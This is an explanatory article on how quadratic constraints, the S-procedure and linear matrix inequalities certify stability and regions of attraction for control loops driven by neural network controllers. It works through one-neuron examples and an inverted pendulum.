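# Stability and reachability certificates for feedback loops with neural network controllers

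## Feedback loops with neural network controllers and what a certificate proves

A feedback controller reads the state of a physical system and computes the next command, such as a torque, a steering angle or a valve opening. Control engineers call the system under control the plant, and the plant joined to its controller the closed loop. The controller used to be a formula short enough to analyse on paper. It can now also be a neural network with thousands of weights, set by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) or by imitating another controller.

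Performing well in every test doesn't prove that a neural network controller keeps the feedback loop stable. Each command changes the state, which the network uses to compute the next command, so a small error may shrink or grow from step to step. A stability certificate is a proof that the loop is stable from every starting state in a given region. A reachability certificate is a set that provably contains all states the loop can be in after a given number of steps. One family of methods obtains both in much the same way. These methods describe each neuron by a quadratic inequality, combine the inequalities with a model of the plant, and use convex optimisation to search for the proof.

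### The loop

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, start from a plant that is linear and does not change with time:

$$x(k+1)=A\,x(k)+B\,u(k),\qquad u(k)=\pi(x(k)).$$

Here $x(k)$ is the state at step $k$ (for a pendulum, its angle and angular velocity), $u(k)$ is the command, $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices, and $\pi$ is the network. The network is feedforward, so the state passes through the layers once, in order, and the network stores nothing between steps. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies a scalar activation function to every entry. Common choices are tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which maps $\nu$ to $\max(0,\nu)$. The output layer does the same without the activation function.

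An equilibrium is a state $x_*$ with $x_*=Ax_*+B\pi(x_*)$, so a loop that starts there stays there. It is stable if, for any chosen distance, trajectories that start close enough to $x_*$ stay within that distance of it. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and trajectories that start close enough converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to $x_*$. The reachable set after $k$ steps is the set of values $x(k)$ can take from a given set of starting states.

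A loop with one state and one neuron already shows most of what can happen:

$$x(k+1)=a\,x(k)-0.5\tanh(x(k)).$$

For $a=0.9$, every trajectory converges to zero. From the starting interval $[-1,1]$, the reachable set is about $[-0.52,\,0.52]$ after one step and about $[-0.23,\,0.23]$ after two. The right-hand side increases with $x$, so it is enough to follow the two endpoints. This shortcut does not work in several dimensions. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) points out that the set of outputs a network produces from a set of inputs is in general not convex and very hard to compute exactly. The practical aim is therefore to find a simpler set that encloses it.

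With $a=1.1$, the state grows by 10% a step without control. Near zero, $\tanh(x)$ is almost $x$, so the closed loop multiplies the state by roughly 0.6 each step and the state converges to zero. But $|\tanh(x)|$ never exceeds 1, so the controller can move the state by at most 0.5 a step, which is less than the growth of $0.1|x|$ once $|x|$ is above 5. The region of attraction is the interval between about −4.9995 and 4.9995, and a state that starts beyond these endpoints diverges.

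### Why simulation cannot prove stability

Suppose an engineer runs the loop with $a=1.1$ ten million times from random starting states between −4 and 4. Every run converges, so the tests do not reveal the boundary near 5. Sampling a wider range would reveal it in this case. But with six state variables, a grid of only ten values per variable takes a million runs, and a region of starting states from which the loop fails to converge can still lie between the grid points.

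A run can also be too short to reveal instability. From 5.01, just outside the region of attraction, the state after twenty steps is about 5.07. The loop is diverging, but so slowly at first that on a plot it seems to hold its position with a small offset. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that Monte Carlo simulation (runs from random starting states) can be used to investigate stability, but it comes with no formal guarantee. However, one run that settles somewhere else is enough to refute a claimed region of attraction.

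A proof must cover all states at once, and the classical way to do this is with a Lyapunov function, a function $V$ of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreases at each step. With $a=0.9$, $V(x)=x^2$ works. The next state lies between $0.4x$ and $0.9x$, so $V$ falls by at least 19 per cent per step from any starting state, and no simulation is needed. When the state has several variables, the usual candidate is $V(x)=(x-x_*)^\top P\,(x-x_*)$, where $P$ is a positive definite matrix, meaning that $V$ is positive everywhere except at $x_*$. Finding a certificate then means finding the entries of $P$.

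The proof covers only the model. If $A$ and $B$ are wrong, the state reaches the network late, or the actuator does not follow the network's commands, the theorem is still true but may guarantee little about the machine. Much of the later theory adds such errors to the model so that the proof covers them too.

The analysis also assumes that an equilibrium exists. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, note that nonzero biases can shift the equilibrium or leave the loop with none. With $a=1$ and an output bias of 0.3, the one-neuron loop has its equilibrium at $x\approx0.69$ instead of zero. With a bias of 0.6, the state increases by at least 0.1 at every step, so there is no equilibrium.

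### Separating the network into a linear part and its activations

Checking $V$ for a real network is hard because the activation functions are nested, so the network computes tanh of a weighted sum of tanhs of weighted sums. The standard remedy is to separate the activation functions from the rest and keep everything else in one matrix. For neuron $i$, the pre-activation $v_i$ is the input to its activation function, and $w_i$ is the output.

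Take a network with two inputs, a first layer of two tanh neurons, a second layer of one, and no biases:

$$v_1=x_1+0.5x_2,\quad v_2=-0.5x_1+x_2,\quad v_3=0.8w_1-0.6w_2,\quad u=-1.5w_3.$$

All four equations are linear in the states and the neuron outputs. In matrix form they read

$$\begin{bmatrix}u\\ v_1\\ v_2\\ v_3\end{bmatrix}=
\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0&-1.5&0\\ 1&0.5&0&0&0&0\\ -0.5&1&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0.8&-0.6&0&0\end{bmatrix}}_{N}
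\begin{bmatrix}x_1\\ x_2\\ w_1\\ w_2\\ w_3\\ 1\end{bmatrix},\qquad w_i=\tanh(v_i).$$

The last column of $N$ holds the biases, which are all zero here. The remaining entries form four blocks. $N_{ux}$ maps the state directly to the command and is zero in an ordinary feedforward network. $N_{uw}=[0\;\;0\;\;{-1.5}]$ maps neuron outputs to the command. $N_{vx}$ holds the first-layer weights, and $N_{vw}$ holds the weights between hidden layers. The equations so far describe the network exactly, in the form that Yin and colleagues use for any depth.

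Together, the plant equation and this one describe the closed loop as a linear system in feedback with a stack of scalar functions. This is a Lur'e system, which *The Yakubovich S-Lemma Revisited* (2022) defines as a linear time-invariant system in feedback with a nonlinearity. Nikolakopoulou, Hong and Braatz (2022) draw the same connection for deep networks. Eighty years of theory therefore apply, with the complication that the nonlinearity now has one component for every neuron.

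### Sector bounds and slope bounds

The next step does lose information, because it replaces the exact curve $w=\varphi(v)$ with an inequality that every point of the curve satisfies.

A function lies in the sector $[\alpha,\beta]$ if its graph runs between the lines through the origin with slopes $\alpha$ and $\beta$. As an inequality,

$$(\varphi(\nu)-\alpha\nu)\,(\beta\nu-\varphi(\nu))\ge 0\quad\text{for all }\nu.$$

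Both tanh and ReLU lie in the sector $[0,1]$. Multiplying out, with $v$ for the input and $w$ for the output, turns the sector bound into a quadratic constraint:

$$(\alpha+\beta)\,vw-\alpha\beta\,v^2-w^2\ge0.$$

For the sector $[0,1]$ this is just $w(v-w)\ge0$: the output has the same sign as the input and is no larger.

A slope bound is stricter. It requires that the line through any two points of the graph have a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

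$$\alpha\le\frac{\varphi(\nu)-\varphi(\nu')}{\nu-\nu'}\le\beta\quad\text{for all }\nu\ne\nu'.$$

A function with this property that passes through the origin also lies in the sector $[\alpha,\beta]$, as setting $\nu'=0$ shows. The converse is false, since $\nu\sin^2(10\nu)$ stays in the sector $[0,1]$ but oscillates more and more steeply as $\nu$ grows. Fazlyab and colleagues list tanh, ReLU and the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-\nu})$ as functions with slopes in $[0,1]$. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so it lies in no finite sector through the origin, and a sector for it has to be centred at a point on its curve. Its steepest slope is only 0.25, so $[0,1]$ is a loose bound.

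Once the inequalities have replaced the activation curves, the analysis covers every network with the same weights whose activations satisfy those inequalities, including tanh and ReLU versions. Fazlyab and colleagues' method relies on the fact that a property that holds for this whole class also holds for the original network. According to *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025), the representation makes linear matrix inequalities possible "at the expense of introducing conservatism". The test will therefore fail to certify some behaviour that in fact holds.

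### The S-procedure: one matrix inequality from many constraints

Return to the one-neuron loop with $a=0.9$ and $V(x)=x^2$, and write $w$ for $\tanh(x)$. The change in $V$ over one step is

$$(0.9x-0.5w)^2-x^2=-0.19x^2-0.9xw+0.25w^2.$$

If $x$ and $w$ could take any values at all, this would sometimes be positive, for instance at $x=0$, $w=1$. Tanh never produces that pair, and the sector bound $w(x-w)\ge0$ rules it out. Now add 0.9 times the left side of the sector bound to the change in $V$. The mixed terms cancel, and what remains is

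$$-0.19x^2-0.65w^2,$$

which is negative for every pair $(x,w)$ other than $(0,0)$, whether tanh produces it or not. On the pairs that do occur, the added term was zero or positive, so the change in $V$ by itself is at most $-0.19x^2$. That completes the proof of stability from every starting state.

This trick is the S-procedure, and the factor 0.9 is a multiplier. To show that one quadratic expression is negative wherever several others are nonnegative, it is enough to find nonnegative multipliers that make the first expression plus the weighted sum of the others negative everywhere. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-time Lure Systems with Slope-restricted Odd Monotonic Nonlinearities* (2015) states this rule for several constraints in the discrete-time case. It states the implication in one direction, that such multipliers prove the claim.

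With a full network there is one multiplier $\lambda_i\ge0$ per neuron. Let $\Lambda$ be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers and put the equilibrium at the origin. Four matrices act on the stacked vector of states and neuron outputs. $G=[A+BN_{ux}\;\;BN_{uw}]$ gives the next state, $N_v=[N_{vx}\;\;N_{vw}]$ gives the pre-activations, and $E_x=[I\;\;0]$ and $E_w=[0\;\;I]$ pick out the state and the neuron outputs. For activations in the sector $[0,1]$ the condition is

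$$G^\top PG-E_x^\top PE_x+\tfrac12\big(N_v^\top\Lambda E_w+E_w^\top\Lambda N_v\big)-E_w^\top\Lambda E_w\prec0,$$

where $\prec0$ means negative definite. It looks worse than it is. Multiply from both sides by the stacked vector, and the two terms with $P$ become $V(x(k+1))-V(x(k))$, while the terms with $\Lambda$ become $\sum_i\lambda_i w_i(v_i-w_i)$. The condition is the one-neuron calculation again, for all neurons together. It is the global-sector version of the stability theorem of Yin and colleagues.

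A test that uses the global sector $[0,1]$ cannot certify a network that stabilises an unstable plant, which is often the reason for having a controller. The zero function lies in this sector, so the test must hold with every neuron switched off. The inequality then reduces to $A^\top PA-P\prec0$, which means that the plant is stable without a controller. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, make a stable linear part a basic requirement. For unstable plants, the usual solution is a local sector bound, a narrower sector that holds only while the pre-activations stay within limits.

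### What the solver returns

In the big inequality the plant and the weights are known, and $P$ and $\Lambda$ are not. Both enter linearly. That makes it a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, write in the general form

$$F_0+y_1F_1+\dots+y_mF_m\succ0$$

with given symmetric matrices $F_j$ and unknown numbers $y_j$. The solutions form a convex set, so a search cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best. A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear function of the unknowns over such a set, for example to pick the $P$ that certifies a large region. Algorithms solve these problems in polynomial time.

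For the three-neuron network above with a two-state plant, the matrix is 5 by 5 and there are six unknowns, three in $P$ and three multipliers. With 64 neurons, the matrix is 66 by 66. The matrix grows with the total number of neurons, which Wang and colleagues call the main limitation of the approach for deep and wide networks.

If the LMI has a solution, the solver returns numbers for $P$ and $\Lambda$, which are the certificate. Checking them is far easier than finding them, because it only involves substituting them into the matrix and computing its eigenvalues. Solvers use rounded arithmetic, so a margin is prudent. Yin and colleagues suggest requiring the matrix to be below $-10^{-6}I$ instead of zero.

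If no $P$ and $\Lambda$ satisfy the inequality, the solver can return a second matrix that proves this. The proof does not determine whether the loop is stable.

Consider the plant $x(k+1)=0.9x(k)+u(k)$ with two neurons that receive the same input and cancel: $u=\tanh(x)-\tanh(x)$. The command is always zero, so the loop is stable. But the sector bounds don't relate the two neurons' outputs, so they allow $w_1=x$ together with $w_2=0$, which makes the next state $1.9x$. Because the state grows for this pair, no choice of $P$ and multipliers passes the test. Further constraints can add the missing information that both neurons apply the same function.

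A quadratic $V$ may also be too simple a shape for the loop at hand. And the S-procedure can itself lose something even when the constraints are strong enough. Pólik and Terlaky (2007), in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, trace the exact result to Vladimir Yakubovich in 1971: with a single quadratic constraint that some point satisfies strictly, a multiplier exists whenever the claim is true. With two or more constraints this breaks down in general. Their survey includes an example with three variables. The constraints are

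$$x_2^2+x_3^2\le2.1x_1^2,\quad x_1^2+x_3^2\le2.1x_2^2,\quad x_1^2+x_2^2\le2.1x_3^2,$$

and the claim is that under them

$$x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2+2.2(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)\ge0.$$

The claim is true because the last expression is negative only when the sum of the three variables is close to zero, and the constraints prevent this by forcing the variables to be nearly equal in size. Yet no choice of multipliers proves it. On the plane $x_1+x_2+x_3=0$, the expression is negative, and each constraint, written as left side minus right side, is negative when averaged over all directions in the plane. Any sum of the expression and the constraints with nonnegative weights on the constraints therefore has a negative average, so it must be negative somewhere. A network supplies one constraint per neuron, so the exact result for a single constraint does not apply.

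### From absolute stability to neural networks

The first LMI in control theory dates from around 1890, when Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that a linear differential equation $\dot x=Ax$ is stable exactly when some positive definite $P$ satisfies $A^\top P+PA\prec0$, and that one can find $P$ by solving linear equations. In the 1940s Anatolii Lur'e, Postnikov and others in the Soviet Union studied control systems with a nonlinear actuator. They sought stability for every nonlinearity in a given sector, which became known as absolute stability. Boyd and colleagues, who tell this history, add that the early researchers checked their conditions by hand, which limited them to systems of second or third order.

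In the early 1960s Yakubovich, Popov, Kalman and others turned the conditions into graphical tests that engineers could apply to larger systems. These tests did not extend usefully to more than one nonlinearity, which made them impractical for neural networks, since even a small one has dozens. In 1982 Pyatnitskii and Skorodinskii got around this limit by posing Lur'e's problem with several nonlinearities as a convex optimisation problem and solving it by computer. In 1988 Nesterov and Nemirovskii developed interior-point methods that made LMIs quick to solve in practice.

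*System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Megretski and Rantzer, 1997) gave the multiplier methods a common framework. An integral quadratic constraint bounds filtered signals over time instead of single input-output pairs, so it can also describe delays and unmodelled dynamics.

Work on neural networks adopted these methods with few changes. Jin and Lavaei bounded the partial derivatives of a whole reinforcement-learning policy and certified every policy within the bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues wrote constraints for individual neurons, but only for a network without a plant. Yin and colleagues then combined neuron-level constraints with a plant model and a Lyapunov function. Besides quadratic-constraint methods, *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) lists mixed-integer programs that certify a network by comparing it with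 an existing robust controller, and Reach-SDP, which uses semidefinite programs to enclose reachable sets. By September 2026, Wang and colleagues had reduced the closed-loop LMI so that its size depends on the widths of the last two layers rather than on the network's depth.

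## An inverted pendulum: sector bounds and an ellipsoidal region of attraction

A pendulum balanced upright falls over without control, so the global sector $[0,1]$ can't certify any controller for it. Narrower sectors can, but they hold only while the pre-activations stay within limits, so the proof must also show that they do. The first theorem of Yin and colleagues uses one semidefinite program to prove both stability and that the pre-activations stay within these limits. A loop with one state and one neuron shows the idea.

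### An unstable plant with one neuron

Take the loop

$$x(k+1)=1.2\,x(k)-\tanh(x(k)).$$

Without control, the state grows by 20 per cent per step. The region of attraction is the open interval between about −4.9995 and 4.9995, the same as for the loop with $a=1.1$ in the previous section, because the outer equilibria of both loops solve $0.2x=\tanh(x)$.

The global sector includes $w=0$, so it certifies nothing here. Suppose $|x|\le\bar v$. The ratio $\tanh(x)/x$ is close to 1 near zero and falls as $|x|$ grows, so it is smallest at the ends of this interval. Tanh therefore lies in the sector $[\alpha,1]$ with $\alpha=\tanh(\bar v)/\bar v$, and the next state lies between $0.2x$ and $(1.2-\alpha)x$.

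| $\bar v$ | $\alpha$ | largest factor per step, $1.2-\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.438 |
| 3 | 0.332 | 0.868 |
| 4.9 | 0.204 | 0.996 |
| 5.1 | 0.196 | 1.004 |

The state shrinks whenever $\alpha>0.2$, which means for every $\bar v$ below 4.9995. The local sector certifies everything up to the true limit.

The S-procedure finds the same answer. For $V(x)=x^2$ the change over one step is $0.44x^2-2.4xw+w^2$. With $\bar v=3$, adding three times the sector expression $(w-0.332x)(x-w)$ gives

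$$-0.555x^2+1.595xw-2w^2,$$

which is negative for every pair except $(0,0)$. Any multiplier between about 1.5 and 5.9 would do. As $\bar v$ approaches 4.9995, this range shrinks to the single value 2.5.

The analysis is not conservative in this example, for two reasons. The S-procedure is exact because there is only one constraint, and the lower sector line touches the tanh curve at $x=\pm\bar v$, where the loop converges most slowly. Neither holds for a controller with 64 neurons. In one dimension, if $|x|$ shrinks, the next state also stays in the interval where the sector holds, but in two dimensions a state can come closer to the equilibrium by one measure while some neuron's pre-activation grows, possibly beyond the range where its sector bound holds.

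### Local and offset sectors

A function $\varphi$ satisfies the local sector $[\alpha,\beta]$ on an interval around zero if the sector inequality holds for every input in that interval. Many networks have biases, however, and their neurons do not sit at zero when the loop is at its equilibrium. Yin and colleagues therefore centre each sector at the neuron's own equilibrium point $(\nu_*,\varphi(\nu_*))$. For limits $\underline\nu\le\nu_*\le\bar\nu$ the offset local sector requires

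$$\big(\Delta\varphi-\alpha\,\Delta\nu\big)\big(\beta\,\Delta\nu-\Delta\varphi\big)\ge0\quad\text{for all }\nu\in[\underline\nu,\bar\nu],$$

where $\Delta\nu=\nu-\nu_*$ and $\Delta\varphi=\varphi(\nu)-\varphi(\nu_*)$. For tanh, $\beta=1$ always works. To find the lower slope, draw a line from the equilibrium point to the point of the curve at each end of the interval. The line to the point at $\nu$ has slope

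$$s(\nu)=\frac{\Delta\varphi}{\Delta\nu}=\frac{\tanh\nu-\tanh\nu_*}{\nu-\nu_*},$$

and $\alpha$ is the smaller of $s(\underline\nu)$ and $s(\bar\nu)$.

The loop $x(k+1)=x(k)-0.5\tanh(x(k))+0.3$ has its equilibrium at $x_*\approx0.69$, where tanh equals 0.6. The line from this point on the tanh curve to the point one unit to the right has slope 0.335, because the curve flattens there, and the line to the point one unit to the left has slope 0.898. Within one unit of $x_*$, the sector therefore has lower slope $\alpha=0.335$ and upper slope 0.898 instead of 1. The distance from the equilibrium then shrinks at each step to between 0.55 and 0.83 of its previous value. The global sector around the same point allows a factor of 1, so it is too loose to prove that the distance decreases.

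An offset lowers $\alpha$, though. An interval of the same width centred at zero gives $\alpha=0.762$. A neuron that rests on the flat part of its curve responds weakly to changes on one side, and any valid sector must include that weak response.

For the whole network, each neuron has its own limits, its own sector $[\alpha_i,\beta_i]$ and its own multiplier $\lambda_i\ge0$. While all pre-activations are within their limits,

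$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,(\Delta w_i-\alpha_i\Delta v_i)(\beta_i\Delta v_i-\Delta w_i)\ge0,$$

because no term of the sum is negative.

### Interval bounds from the first layer to the last

The sector bounds require limits on every neuron's pre-activation, but Yin and colleagues choose these limits only for the first layer. First-layer pre-activations are linear in the state, so their limits are easy to check later. Interval bound propagation then gives the limits for deeper layers. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used this method to train image classifiers that provably withstand small changes to the image.

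Suppose the outputs of one layer lie between $\underline w$ and $\bar w$, entry by entry. Let $c=\tfrac12(\bar w+\underline w)$ be the centre of the box and $r=\tfrac12(\bar w-\underline w)$ its half-width. If the next layer has weights $W$ and biases $b$, its pre-activations lie between

$$Wc+b-|W|\,r\quad\text{and}\quad Wc+b+|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values. To get the largest pre-activation, each input goes to the top of its range if its weight is positive and to the bottom if its weight is negative. Tanh and ReLU never decrease, so applying them to the two ends gives the range of the layer's outputs, and the calculation repeats for the next layer. Gowal and colleagues put its cost at two forward passes through the network.

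In the three-neuron network of the previous section, let both first-layer pre-activations lie in $[-0.5,0.5]$. The first-layer outputs then lie in $[-0.462,0.462]$, and the first-layer sectors are $[0.924,1]$. The third neuron's pre-activation is $0.8w_1-0.6w_2$, so it lies within $1.4\times0.462=0.647$ of zero, and the neuron's sector is $[0.880,1]$.

These intervals are correct but can be far too wide, because the calculation treats neurons in the same layer as independent. Suppose two neurons both compute $\tanh(x)$ and a third receives their difference. The difference is always zero, but for $|x|\le1$ interval propagation gives the range $[-1.52,1.52]$, because it allows one neuron to be at its maximum while the other is at its minimum. A controller with 32 first-layer neurons and only two states has many such dependencies, since all 32 pre-activations depend on the same two numbers.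 Interval propagation ignores them and assumes that every first-layer output can take its worst-case value at the same time.

In deeper networks, the loss recurs at every layer. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) observes that the bounds often become vacuous on deep networks. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) likewise describes them as quick to compute but typically loose, and uses them as a starting point for CROWN. CROWN carries linear bounds backwards through the network and so keeps some of the dependence between neurons. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) uses linear bounds on each layer to compute sectors for a whole tanh network, which can then be used in a stability test.

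The simple version is still used, and for a two-layer network the loss is often tolerable. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction--Diffusion PDEs* (November 2026) computed its sectors by the procedure of Yin and colleagues, for controllers that act at the edge of a medium in which a substance spreads and reacts.

### The two matrix inequalities

The certificate is an ellipsoid around the equilibrium,

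$$\mathcal E=\{x:(x-x_*)^\top P\,(x-x_*)\le1\}.$$

It must satisfy a decrease condition, which makes $V(x)=(x-x_*)^\top P(x-x_*)$ fall at every step, and a containment condition, which keeps the ellipsoid where the sectors hold. Let $D_\alpha$ and $D_\beta$ be the diagonal matrices of the lower and upper slopes. The decrease condition is the inequality from the previous section, in the same notation, with the global sector replaced by the local ones:

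$$G^\top PG-E_x^\top PE_x-N_v^\top\Lambda D_\alpha D_\beta N_v+\tfrac12\big(N_v^\top\Lambda(D_\alpha+D_\beta)E_w+E_w^\top\Lambda(D_\alpha+D_\beta)N_v\big)-E_w^\top\Lambda E_w\prec0.$$

The parts that contain $\Lambda$ together make up the sector term. Setting $D_\alpha=0$ and $D_\beta=I$ recovers the global version. The slopes are fixed before the solver starts, so the inequality is still linear in $P$ and $\Lambda$.

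For the containment condition, let $W_i$ be the row of first-layer weights that enters neuron $i$, and let $\bar v_i$ be the limit on its pre-activation, with the interval symmetric around the equilibrium value $v_{*,i}$. For every first-layer neuron,

$$\begin{bmatrix}(\bar v_i-v_{*,i})^2&W_i\\ W_i^\top&P\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

By the Schur complement, this holds exactly when $W_iP^{-1}W_i^\top\le(\bar v_i-v_{*,i})^2$. The largest value of $W_i(x-x_*)$ over the ellipsoid is $\sqrt{W_iP^{-1}W_i^\top}$, so the condition places the ellipsoid inside the strip of states for which neuron $i$ stays within its limits. The first layer has 32 neurons, so the ellipsoid must fit inside the intersection of 32 strips.

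A rough pendulum model with a single neuron is small enough to check by hand. With $\theta$ for the angle from upright, $\omega$ for the angular velocity and steps of 0.02 seconds, take

$$\theta^+=\theta+0.02\,\omega,\qquad \omega^+=0.39\,\theta+0.73\,\omega-0.37\tanh(v),\qquad v=3\theta+0.3\,\omega,$$

where the plus sign marks the next step. Limit the pre-activation to $|v|\le2.5$, which gives the sector $[0.395,1]$. The candidate is

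$$V=1.6\,\theta^2+0.16\,\theta\omega+0.04\,\omega^2,\qquad P=\begin{bmatrix}1.6&0.08\\0.08&0.04\end{bmatrix}.$$

For the containment condition, $W=[3\;\;0.3]$ gives $WP^{-1}W^\top=6.25=2.5^2$, so the ellipse just touches the edges of its strip.

The decrease condition needs to be checked only at the two edges of the sector, $w=0.395v$ and $w=v$. Each edge makes the loop linear, and $V$ decreases along the trajectories of both linear systems. It also decreases for every slope in between, because the next value of $V$ is a convex function of the slope. The ellipse $V\le1$ is therefore a certified region of attraction. It contains every state at rest with an angle up to 0.79 rad. In this model the loop has a second equilibrium at 0.94 rad, so no method could certify states at rest beyond that angle.

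### Why the proof is not circular

The sector bounds hold only if the pre-activations stay within their limits, which requires that the state not stray too far. But the proof that the state stays close enough relies on the sector bounds. An induction over the time steps, with the hypothesis that $x(k)$ lies in $\mathcal E$, avoids this apparent circularity.

1. By the containment condition, every first-layer pre-activation is within its limits at step $k$.
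2. By interval propagation, so is every deeper pre-activation. All local sectors therefore hold at step $k$.
3. Multiply the decrease condition from both sides by the vector of the deviations $x(k)-x_*$ and $w(k)-w_*$. Unless $x(k)=x_*$, the result is $V(x(k+1))-V(x(k))+\text{(sum of sector terms)}<0$.
4. The sector terms are nonnegative by step 2, so $V(x(k+1))<V(x(k))\le1$.
5. Hence $x(k+1)$ lies in $\mathcal E$, and the argument starts again from there.

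The proof uses the sector bounds only at the current state, so it assumes nothing about future states. The starting state is in the ellipsoid by assumption, and each round shows that the next state is too.

Since the decrease condition is strict, there is some $\epsilon>0$ with $V(x(k+1))-V(x(k))\le-\epsilon\|x(k)-x_*\|^2$. Summing over all steps shows that the squared distances to $x_*$ add up to at most $V(x(0))/\epsilon$. Because this sum is finite, its terms go to zero, so the state converges to $x_*$. Smaller ellipsoids of the same shape are also invariant, so $x_*$ is stable in the strict sense that trajectories starting close to it stay close.

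The guarantee covers only level sets of $V$ (ellipsoids) that fit entirely inside the strips. A decrease in $V$ keeps the state inside a level set, but the state can still leave the strips if that level set extends beyond them. This happens when the one-neuron pendulum starts at $\theta=1.3$ and $\omega=-5$, leaning far over but swinging back fast. The pre-activation is 2.4, within the limit, and $V$ falls from 2.66 to 2.12 in the first step, as the sector bounds imply. But the pre-activation rises to 2.55, where the sector bound no longer holds. The torque is then too weak, and the trajectory eventually diverges.

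Many matrices $P$ usually satisfy both conditions, and the solver should return one with a large ellipsoid. Yin and colleagues minimise the trace of $P$, which is linear in the unknowns. The trace equals the sum of $1/a_j^2$ over the semi-axes $a_j$, so minimising it mainly lengthens the shortest axis. The trace also depends on units, so measuring the angular velocity in degrees per second instead of radians per second can change which ellipse counts as the largest.

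### Choosing the first-layer bound

The user must fix the first-layer limits before the solver runs, since the sectors depend on them. Wider limits widen the strips, which leaves room for a larger ellipsoid, but they also loosen the sectors, which makes the decrease condition harder to satisfy. In the one-neuron pendulum, some $P$ satisfies the condition with $\bar v=2.5$. With $\bar v=3$ the lower slope drops to 0.332, and no $P$ does, because a controller on that edge of the sector is too weak to hold the pendulum up.

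The loosening compounds from layer to layer. In the three-neuron network, a first-layer limit of 0.5 gives lower slopes of 0.924 in the first layer and 0.880 in the second, while a limit of 2 gives 0.482 and 0.648. Multiplying the two slopes gives the weakest response that the sectors allow along a path through both layers, which is 81 per cent of the response near zero for a limit of 0.5 and 31 per cent for a limit of 2.

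The usual remedy is to give all first-layer neurons the same limit, solve one semidefinite program for each value of that limit on a grid, and keep the largest ellipsoid. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*. Their plant is a similar pendulum, and their network also has two layers of 32 tanh neurons, but it receives a new measurement only when a triggering rule requires one. They tried limits of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, and found the largest ellipse at 0.45 under both of their triggering rules.

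Under one rule, Ma and colleagues got their largest ellipse with an upper sector slope of 0.97. But $\tanh(\nu)/\nu$ is above 0.97 for all nonzero $|\nu|$ below about 0.3, so the constraint is false near the equilibrium, where the loop is meant to settle. That ellipse may well lie in the region of attraction, but the analysis doesn't prove it. Under the other rule, the best upper slope was 1.03, which is valid but looser than necessary, since a slope of 1 is enough for tanh. Any $P$ that passes with a loose sector also passes with a tighter one inside it, so loosening the sector can't enlarge the best ellipse, which suggests that the solver didn't find it. Ma and colleagues minimise $\log\det P$ to maximise the ellipse's area, and they call the problem convex. But $\log\det P$ is concave in $P$, so a solver may stop short of the minimum.

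Using the same limit for every neuron is restrictive. The neurons with the largest weights have the narrowest strips, so they constrain the ellipsoid, which does not reach the edges of the other strips. Separate limits would help, but a grid search over 32 of them is impractical. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020) also leaves the range to the user and names optimising it as a direction for future research. In *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (2024), the solver jointly chooses the ellipsoid and the region where the sector condition holds, using a single LMI. However, that sector condition is valid for saturation, a straight line cut off at a maximum and a minimum, but not for activation functions in general.

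### The pendulum and its certificate

The pendulum of Yin and colleagues has a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.5 Nms/rad. Its angle $\theta$ from upright obeys

$$ml^2\,\ddot\theta=mgl\sin\theta-\mu\dot\theta+u,$$

where $u$ is the motor torque. The torque limit is 0.7 Nm. Gravity pulls with at most $mgl\approx0.74$ Nm, so the motor is slightly too weak to hold the pendulum horizontal. At full torque it can hold a resting pendulum up to about 1.26 rad, or 72 degrees. Left alone near the upright position, the pendulum falls away at a rate that adds about 2.7 per cent to its deviation every 0.02 seconds, which is the sampling time.

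The controller is a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning. During training, the network outputs the mean of a random command, and training adjusts the weights to make commands that earn more reward more likely. After training, the controller applies the mean directly. Yin and colleagues kept all biases at zero during training, so the upright position is an equilibrium from the start.

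The first theorem needs a linear plant, and $\sin\theta$ isn't linear. Yin and colleagues write it as $\theta-q$ with $q=\theta-\sin\theta$. The plant becomes a linear system with an extra input $q$:

$$ml^2\,\ddot\theta=mgl\,\theta-mgl\,q-\mu\dot\theta+u.$$

The analysis can treat $q$ like a neuron, as a function of one variable with known bounds. For $|\theta|\le0.73$ rad, about 42 degrees, $q$ lies in the sector $[0,0.087]$, whose upper slope is $(0.73-\sin0.73)/0.73$. The derivative of $q$ is $1-\cos\theta$, which stays in $[0,0.2548]$. Within these angles the linear model overstates gravity by less than 10 per cent.

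The sector bound on $q$ holds at each instant and adds one more term with a multiplier to the decrease condition. The slope bound compares $q$ at consecutive steps, so it requires an integral quadratic constraint, whose filter stores information from the previous step. The pendulum analysis therefore uses the paper's second theorem, which extends the first to plants with such extra components. The proof has the same structure, with the filter's memory added to the state.

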